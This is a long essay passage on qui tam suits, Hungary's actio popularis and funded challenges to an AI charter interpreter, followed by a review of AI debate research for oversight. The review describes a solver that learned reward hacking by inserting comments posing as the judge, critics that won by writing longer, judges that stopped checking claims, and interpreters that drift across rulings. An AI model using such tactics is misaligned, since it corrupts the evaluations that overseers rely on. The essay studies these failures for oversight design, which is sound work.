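Judge Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, describes how a case proceeds. The relator files the complaint in secret and serves it only on the government, which has 60 days, or longer if a court allows, to investigate and decide whether to take over. If the government declines, the relator may continue alone. The government can step in later, and can have the case dismissed over the relator's objection.

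Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at a company running three sites of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She reported her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration, and the company fired her the same day. In 2021 she sued, alleging fraud. The government first declined to join the suit and later asked the court to dismiss her fraud claims, arguing that they lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden its agencies. In November 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal because the claims "remain the Government's to control".

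A successful relator typically receives 15% to 30% of the recovery, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Relators filed 1,297 qui tam cases in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September, up from 980 the year before, each a record at the time. Qui tam cases accounted for about $5.3 billion of the year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments.

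Relators received only about $330 million of that, or 6%. This seems to be mainly because the year's total includes judgments not yet collected. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* explains that a $1.6 billion judgment against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary and a $290 million judgment against CVS Caremark were on appeal, so the relators in those cases had received nothing.

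### Good cases, or just more of them?

The reward attracts cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* show 31 new qui tam cases in fiscal 1987, the first year after Congress increased the incentives, and 18,253 from then until September 2025. These cases produced $61 billion, about 71% of everything the government won under the Act. Officials might have discovered some of the fraud anyway, but that total makes it hard to dismiss the cases as worthless.

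The department declines to join most qui tam cases, but those cases have produced only 13% of the money recovered in qui tam cases, or about 10% excluding 2025, which had two huge judgments. The department may be good at picking strong claims, or its investigators may make the claims they work on stronger. These explanations are hard to separate, as they were in the studies of the EU's Advocates General. Recoveries also include settlements, and a company may settle a weak claim to avoid the expense of a trial.

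The recent growth in qui tam filings gives more reason for doubt. Between 2023 and 2025, new health care cases rose from 348 a year to 458, while new cases outside health care and defense rose from 324 to 798. In 2025 this last category accounted for 62% of new cases but only 6% of the money from qui tam cases. Most of that money must have come from cases filed years earlier, so the new ones may yet turn out well. For now, we can infer very little about the quality of the filings from their record number.

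The law has had trouble before with claims that took little work to bring. In 1943 the Supreme Court let a relator's case proceed although the government said he had copied his complaint from a criminal indictment. Congress responded that year by barring suits based on information the government already had. The current law is less strict, but it generally excludes claims based on public information unless the relator was the original source, so the reward in effect pays for inside knowledge.

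An insider would be very useful in the records case, because most customers of the bank branch don't know that the security office has their records. A reward and protection from being fired might lead an employee of that office to bring a secret program to the interpreter instead of leaking it, as Edward Snowden did. These incentives would help less with an argument about what "relevant" means, since anyone can read the charter.

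### The constitutional attack on qui tam

Some judges think private people shouldn't enforce public law. In 2019 a relator named Zafirov accused her employer and related companies of Medicare fraud. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that Zafirov was exercising executive power without a proper appointment as an officer of the United States, and held the qui tam provisions unconstitutional.

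The regional appeals court disagreed on September 1, 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the court held that relators aren't officers because they don't have a continuing position. A relator's role ends with the case, brings at most one payment and can't pass to anyone else. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide two remaining arguments, based on the Constitution's grant of executive power to the president and the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out.

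Qui tam survives in late 2026, but its future is uncertain. Every federal appeals court to decide whether it is constitutional has upheld it, although Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) notes that several of them last considered it more than 20 years ago. In 2023 three Supreme Court justices signaled they were open to reconsidering it. Another appeals court heard the same arguments in March 2026, in the Johnson & Johnson case, but then referred the dispute to mediation and may never rule on them.

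A new charter could avoid this fight by giving residents an express right to challenge rulings, but it would still have to specify who can stop a challenge. Letting the government drop a fraud case makes some sense, because the government is the alleged victim. But in the records case, the city is accused of breaking its own charter, so neither the city nor its security office should be able to stop the challenge.

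### Letting anyone challenge a law

Hungary went furthest in letting people challenge laws. Until January 2012, anyone could ask its Constitutional Court to review a law without showing that it affected them personally, a procedure known as actio popularis. Gárdos-Orosz (2012), in *The Hungarian Constitutional Court in Transition*, writes that the procedure had worked well since the end of communist rule. In 1990, a group opposed to capital punishment used it to get the death penalty struck down.

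Such a petition avoids one of the main weaknesses of fee-shifting. Because it challenges the rule itself rather than its application to one person, the security office couldn't end the case by deleting somebody's file.

Hungary's Constitutional Court offered no bounty, but it still had many cases. It had 1,616 pending at the end of 2011, and during that year it appears to have decided 485 cases and joined another 1,227 to existing ones (Constitutional Court of Hungary, 2017). If so, much of the caseload probably came from people making the same complaint.

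This workload was the usual argument for ending the actio popularis. In February 2011, while preparing a new constitution, the government asked the Venice Commission (2011), which advises European states on constitutional law, for an opinion on the procedure's role. The new constitution replaced the actio popularis with complaints by people who say that a law or court decision has violated their own rights.

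The change also disposed of most of the backlog. The court's figures show that 1,203 of the pending cases ended on January 1, 2012, and 413 carried over. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Constitutional Court* says about 1,600 cases ended without a decision on the merits. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (2012) objected that petitions shouldn't lapse if the laws they challenged might violate the new constitution.

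The reform was convenient for a government that was rewriting much of the country's law. Kazai (*Constitutional Complaint as Orbán’s Tool*, 2022) argues that it gave the court a good justification for shifting its attention from the legislature to the ordinary courts. But the backlog was real, and anyone who runs an AI interpreter and dislikes being challenged will be able to make the same complaint about workload, which may well be true.

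The new procedure was harder to use. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, petitioners needed a lawyer but couldn't get legal aid, and they risked a fine of about €1,700 if the court considered their petition abusive. An ombudsman could also bring cases on the public's behalf, but Szabó reports that Hungary's general ombudsmen had submitted no more than about five petitions a year on average. They had less reason to petition while anyone could do so directly. Even so, five a year is a reason not to make one official the only route to the court.

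### Rewards for challenging an AI interpreter

A charter could let anyone challenge an AI interpreter's reading, as Hungary once let anyone challenge a law, and pay those who succeed. The payment would usually have to come from a fund rather than a share of the recovery, because a challenge that gets 20,000 bank records deleted produces no money to divide. If the security office paid $10 for each of 10,000 rulings a year, the fund could award 1,000 prizes of $100 annually. The charter should fix the fee so that the city can't cut the fund's income when challenges become embarrassing.

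The fund should pay challengers for exposing readings of "relevant" that are too broad or too narrow. If it paid only for narrower readings, challengers would gradually narrow the clause beyond what its drafters intended, and the office might be unable to keep even the suspect's own bank records. The fund should also pay when the office gives in before a ruling, or else it could use the tactic from Lackey.

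Somebody has to decide which challenges succeed. The interpreter already hears the arguments, but it would be judging its own critics if it took on this role. By ruling 147 it rejects almost every sound argument for the narrow reading, so people making those arguments would earn nothing and stop. Challengers would learn to bring only arguments it accepts, such as proof that the office had confused two customers with the same name. The fund would appear active and successful while the departure continued.

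A separate panel could award the prizes. Its members might be people who had read the charter but none of the rulings, perhaps with help from an AI system built by another company. The panel would decide whether the challenge identified a reading that the text doesn't support. If it did, the challenger would get paid even if the interpreter disagreed, and the interpreter would have to rehear the question with an advocate on each side. The panel could also be wrong, but its mistakes would waste money and time without changing what the charter means for anyone.

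The people running the court could check the panel by planting a few invented rulings, some known to depart from the charter and some known to be sound. The share of planted departures that challengers found and the panel confirmed would roughly measure how well the system works. That share would probably be too high, because planted mistakes may be easier to spot than a slow drift over 146 rulings. The court would also have to make sure that nobody relied on the invented rulings.

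### When a challenge costs five dollars

The cost of human lawyers limits the number of weak claims. If a challenge costs $3,000 and the prize is $6,000, filing is worthwhile only with at least an even chance of winning. If an AI advocate can prepare the same challenge for $5, filing is worthwhile with a 1 in 1,200 chance. Any one of the bank branch's customers could then pay for the whole challenge, instead of each contributing $1.50. Thousands of strangers hoping for the prize could also pay for one.

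More unsound challenges can make even a careful panel's awards unreliable. Suppose a panel accepts 90% of sound challenges and only 1% of unsound ones. If it receives 20 sound challenges and 200 unsound ones, it will award about 20 prizes, 18 of them deserved. If AI advocates file 10,000 unsound challenges instead of 200, the panel will award about 118 prizes, 100 of them for unsound challenges.

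Cutting the prize would help, and so would a deposit that challengers lose if they fail. If a challenge costs $5, the prize is $100 and the deposit is $90, filing is again worthwhile only with at least an even chance of winning. That is probably too strict, because later rulings build on an uncorrected departure, so some challenges that are likely to fail are still worth hearing. A deposit of about $5.50 would lower the threshold to a one-in-ten chance. Small deposits would also exclude fewer poor residents than Hungary's fine, although someone who files many weak claims could still lose a lot.

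The court could also pay only the first person to make a particular argument, and join the copies to that case, as the Hungarian court seems to have done. An AI system could easily sort 10,000 challenges by argument, but it should be a different system from the interpreter, which might group a new argument with the hundreds it has already rejected. A challenger who thinks their argument is in the wrong group should be able to ask a person to check.

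## Do results from AI debate carry over to a disputed legal text?

A five-dollar challenge is worth having only if hearing an opponent helps the judge reach the right answer. Researchers have tested this mostly on questions with known answers, comparing a judge's accuracy after an AI debate with its accuracy after a consultancy or with no help. A dispute about the word "relevant" differs from those questions in several ways.

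### When the judge can't see the text

Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage but the judge couldn't. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of argument didn't make people more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4. Judges did better after the human debates than after a consultancy. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that many of the judges' mistakes after a consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

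Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the passage, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges further.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic questions in which nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these questions, and according to Carro and colleagues, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This suggests that much of the earlier benefit came from advocates showing the judge evidence it lacked.

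Nothing would be hidden from an AI interpreter either, so the weaker results are the relevant ones. A human reviewer is in between, with access to all 146 earlier rulings on the records clause but too busy to read them all. An advocate who finds the security office's old promise in a footnote would help that reviewer much as a debater helps a judge by quoting the hidden passage. The results with hidden text may therefore carry over better to human reviewers than to the interpreter.

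### When the judge can see everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. An AI model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debates, another copy of the same model then agreed or disagreed, so neither had to defend a view it thought was wrong. A weaker model decided whether the proposed answer was correct.

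After hearing only the proposer, the judges accepted a wrong answer in 13% to 28% of all rounds, depending on the models. Most of the proposed answers were right, so the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted was higher. The table gives rough estimates of that share, calculated from the error rates in the paper.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Wrong answers accepted after hearing one side | Wrong answers accepted after debate |
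| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 70% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 61% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 38% | 43% |

In the first three pairings, the critic greatly reduced the number of wrong answers the judge accepted, without making it reject more right ones. In the other two, the critic made no significant difference to the judge's overall performance.

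Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when two conditions hold: the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions failed in the last two pairings. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done some checking of its own 82% of the time after hearing one side, but only 31% of the time after a debate. In one case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for that input, and reported 99% confidence. The two conditions are a plausible hypothesis, but five pairings are too few to establish them.

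A stronger judge also gained less from debate. Debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 3, on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, when a copy of the debaters' own model replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge. An AI interpreter would presumably be a strong model, but debate could still help it. Whatever the interpreter's general strength, even a mediocre advocate could easily be better at recognizing mistakes on a clause that the interpreter has come to misread. The second condition is harder to meet, because the interpreter would have to check the advocate's claim against the charter and not against ruling 146.

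In the three pairings where debate helped, a single critique worked as well as a full debate, and further replies left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. Using a single critique could save a court money, but the result may not carry over to a disputed charter. A judge can trace a program's steps after one good hint, whereas one good point about a charter may leave the judge needing to hear the other side's reply.

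### Advocates that learn from experience

Developers often train an AI model by having another AI model score its answers. The trained model may learn to get high scores without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debating an opponent prevents this. They trained a Gemini model to solve contest-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge.

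Without an opponent, the solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time by the point when training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising.

The researchers then added a critic, played by the same model, that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the solver for verified correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those last two results, but that was only about 2 percentage points.

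This worked only with a word limit on the critic. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to fool the judge unless something restrains them. They tested limits of up to 150 words and acknowledge that such limits can stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. That would be a serious problem for an advocate with 146 rulings to answer.

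The critic also developed habits that would cause more trouble in a court than in mathematics. Late in training it rarely conceded, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often objected to ambiguities in the wording of a problem, such as whether "numbers" included complex numbers. These objections seldom won a majority from the mathematics judge. In a dispute over a charter, the parties are arguing about ambiguous wording, so the judge couldn't dismiss such objections as easily.

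In another test, the researchers used the known answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model readily learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect. A critic of an AI interpreter may likewise find it much easier to recognize that the interpreter is wrong than to convince it.

### Advocates that try to agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, questioned whether the two AI systems should be opponents. They collected 620 difficult questions on which two AI models disagreed and one was right. In the debates, each model had to keep defending its own answer. In the alternative method, the two models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then gave the final answer.

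The judges were right 62.1% of the time when the two models tried to agree, 57.0% when each model wrote its arguments without seeing the other's, and 49.2% after a debate. So on these questions, separate arguments helped the judges more than a debate did. But the ranking changed with the judge. In a further comparison using one of the two pairs of models, debate was about 3 points ahead for the stronger judges.

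A court should be wary of the collaborative method. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted whatever they agreed on. Most of the judge's mistakes must therefore have come from cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer, whether because the one that was right gave in or for some other reason. Jiang and colleagues call these "agreement traps". If a resident's advocate gave in at ruling 147, the interpreter would receive a unanimous recommendation to keep everyone's bank records. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both participants are honest, which is a strong assumption to make about the security office's advocate.

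### Advocates with the interpreter's blind spots

Most of these researchers arranged for somebody to argue for the right answer. A court can't do that, and if the advocates are copies of the interpreter, they may all overlook the right answer.

Elasky and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of the danger, because its critics were copies of the proposer and were free to agree with it. The reported error rates imply that these critics endorsed between 22% and 53% of the proposer's wrong answers, depending on the model. Some of those mistakes may have been hard to spot, and the study didn't test models from other companies as critics for comparison. An advocate told to object wouldn't endorse a wrong reading, but it might not find the right objection.

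Using several models wouldn't necessarily solve this. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) reports that leading AI models often agree strongly when judging debates, but that model family, and therefore training data, partly explains the agreement. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) mentions earlier stress tests in which debating models converged on shared misconceptions. Three models accepting the broad reading of "relevant" may therefore be much weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

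### Readings without an answer key

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc describe how a person can check an AI system's claim without understanding the whole argument for it. Suppose an AI system says that a conference schedule meets all 50 of its requirements. If the schedule violates one, checking a random requirement has at least a 1 in 50 chance of exposing the problem, and repeated checks can make a false claim very unlikely to go undetected. But their guarantees cover only statements that are definitely true or false. The claim that a bakery's bank records are "relevant" to a fraud inquiry about one of its customers may not be definitely true or false.

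Some questions in the dispute have definite answers, such as whether the office quoted the drafters' whole sentence or left out half of it, and whether it made a promise in the sixtieth case. Results from debates about code and mathematics should carry over best to questions like these, and a court could ask its advocates to separate these questions from the argument about meaning.

AI models disagree about how to apply written rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) rephrased 56 principles that Anthropic had written for Claude as rules. Five AI models then judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one requiring a response to show a desire "solely for humanity's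 benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. Those rules are vaguer than most charters would be, so models may disagree less often about a more specific clause, such as one about bank records.

When a narrow and a broad reading of a rule gave opposite results, models that had received no instructions also usually sided with the broad one. It isn't clear which side this would help in the records case. A broad meaning of "relevant" helps the office, but He and colleagues associate broad reading with attention to a rule's purpose, and the records clause is presumably meant to limit what the office keeps.

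Telling the models which method of interpretation to use generally made them disagree less, although some methods helped with only some rules. A founding-text court could make its interpreter more predictable by prescribing a method in its charter, but five models with the same instructions could still agree on a reading that the text doesn't support. Disagreement may be more useful to a court than agreement, because the court could have several models read the charter without seeing any of the rulings and appoint advocates wherever the models split.

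In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro and others studied debates on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, which had no answer key. For a typical question, the AI judge chose the same side in about 85% of the debates, whichever models were arguing. The researchers think the judge's own beliefs played a large part, but one side of each question may also have been easier to defend. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, which have different implications for courts. Advocates can do little for a court if the judge follows its own beliefs, but they are doing their job if the judge is responding to the stronger case.

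Debaters who could choose a side and knew something about the judge's character tended to choose the side such a judge would favor. An AI advocate that could pick its own reading of the records clause might pick the one the interpreter already accepts. A court should therefore assign the advocates their readings, even though Elasky and colleagues had good reasons for letting their critics choose.

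### Borrowing an answer key from real courts

Designers of simulated courts often avoid the problem by treating real judgments as the correct answers. *ASP2LJ* (2025) describes AI lawyers that practice on invented cases and then argue real ones before an AI judge. On 120 rare Chinese cases, the judge matched the real court's criminal charge 85.0% of the time with the lawyers' arguments and 79.8% without them, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small sample. The rate was 77.9% when the judge had the arguments but no tool for looking up laws and precedents. The judge matched the real prison term in only 16.1% of cases. GPT-4 matched it in 43.9% without any lawyers' arguments, so the choice of model mattered far more than the arguments did.

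*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 100 Chinese civil cases. The judges either received only the facts or presided over a simulated trial between a plaintiff and a defendant. Another AI model scored each judgment by comparing it with the real one. With the trial, the average score rose from 5.11 to 5.19 for one judge model, 4.68 to 5.03 for a second and 4.98 to 5.31 for a third. The judges in the trials could also look up statutes, so the opposing arguments may explain only part of these modest gains.

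The quality of the summaries mattered more. In a smaller test on 30 cases, replacing the model that summarized the hearings with a weaker one lowered the score by 0.40 or 0.47, more than the trial had raised it for any judge. A court that planned to give its human reviewers a one-paragraph summary of each hearing would need to choose the summarizer carefully.

For an AI interpreter, the bigger problem is deciding which answers count as correct. If the earlier rulings did, an advocate who persuaded the interpreter to return to the charter at ruling 147 would lower the interpreter's score.

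### Mistakes that accumulate

Most of these experiments treat each question separately, whereas a wrong ruling on a charter becomes a reason for the next one.

Kenton and colleagues' training experiment comes closest to this situation. Their solver faced the same judge repeatedly and learned what it would accept, as the security office would with the interpreter. The judge held up much better when a critic was learning at the same time. In preliminary trials, critics that didn't train alongside the solver were no better than no critic. This favors a permanent advocate who can adapt to the office's tactics over a new lawyer for each resident, as long as the advocate doesn't learn only from the interpreter's verdicts.

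However, the judge in that experiment never changed, while an interpreter that follows precedent changes with each ruling. Suppose the office asks for an unsound extension in each of 200 cases, and each extension the interpreter accepts widens the class of permitted records by 1%. If the interpreter made mistakes as often as the Gemini judge in the table, it would accept about 98 after hearing only the office, and the class would grow to about 2.7 times its original size. If it also heard a critic, it would accept about 44, and the class would still grow by more than half, so a large improvement in accuracy on single questions would slow the growth but not stop it.

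Even this calculation assumes that each extension is recognizably wrong when the judge considers it alone, which wasn't true in the records case.

### An experiment with planted departures

None of these studies tests whether opposing advocates help people or AI systems notice a departure that builds up over many rulings. The following experiment, which is a new suggestion, would test this with observers of an interpreter. The experiment proposed earlier would instead test whether a hearing can correct an interpreter that has drifted.

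A group of lawyers would write a fictional charter and a sealed note explaining how each clause applies to a range of cases. They would then prepare 200 runs of 50 rulings, each run about a single clause. In 100 runs, the rulings would depart from the charter, suddenly in some and gradually in others, and in the rest both parties would share a mistaken assumption that nobody questioned. The other 100 runs would stay faithful to the charter but change just as much, for example by applying a clause to new technology, so that reviewers couldn't succeed by flagging every run in which anything changed.

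A second group of lawyers, who hadn't seen the notes, would read the charter and the last few rulings in each run. If they couldn't agree on whether a run had departed from the charter, the researchers would move it to a separate set and replace it. This would make the main test easier than real life, but it would provide an answer key that doesn't depend on precedent. The separate set would show whether advocates make reviewers confident about disputes that have no clear answer.

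Reviewers would then look for departures under one of four conditions, with the same total time in each:

- They compare each ruling with the one before it.
- They compare each ruling with the charter as well.
- They do the same, and also read one critique arguing that the run has departed from the charter.
- They do the same, but hear two advocates, one attacking the run and one defending it.

The second condition could plausibly work as well as the two with advocates, since a similar comparison was enough for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in the phone-records case. The third condition would test whether a single critique is enough for legal texts, as it was for code and logic. The experiment should include both human and AI reviewers, and some advocates should be built on the model that wrote the rulings and others on other companies' models.

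The main results would be the number of departures reviewers found and the number of faithful runs they wrongly flagged. Suppose that reviewers working alone find 40 of 100 departures and wrongly flag 10 of 100 faithful runs, while reviewers who hear advocates find 80 and wrongly flag 30. False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real court, where perhaps only 20 runs in 1,000 would contain a departure. Reviewers working alone would then find 8 departures and raise 98 false alarms, while reviewers with advocates would find 16 and raise 294. Whether the 8 extra departures justify 196 extra false alarms depends on what a rehearing costs and how much harm a departure does.

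An advocate who always objects might also make reviewers more suspicious of everything. To test for this, researchers should have reviewers rate each run from 0 to 100 instead of only flagging it. They could then set the threshold for each condition so that false alarms are equally common, and compare how many departures reviewers find. With 100 planted departures, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share found from 40% to 60%.

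If reviewers who compare rulings with the charter do as well as those who hear advocates, a court doesn't need advocates for this purpose. If advocates help only when they come from another company's model, the court should never use copies of its interpreter as advocates.

To make the test more realistic, some of the gradual departures should come from AI interpreters that drifted on their own after hearing only one side. The second group of lawyers would still decide which of those runs had departed from the charter, and not even the researchers would know in advance where the departure began.
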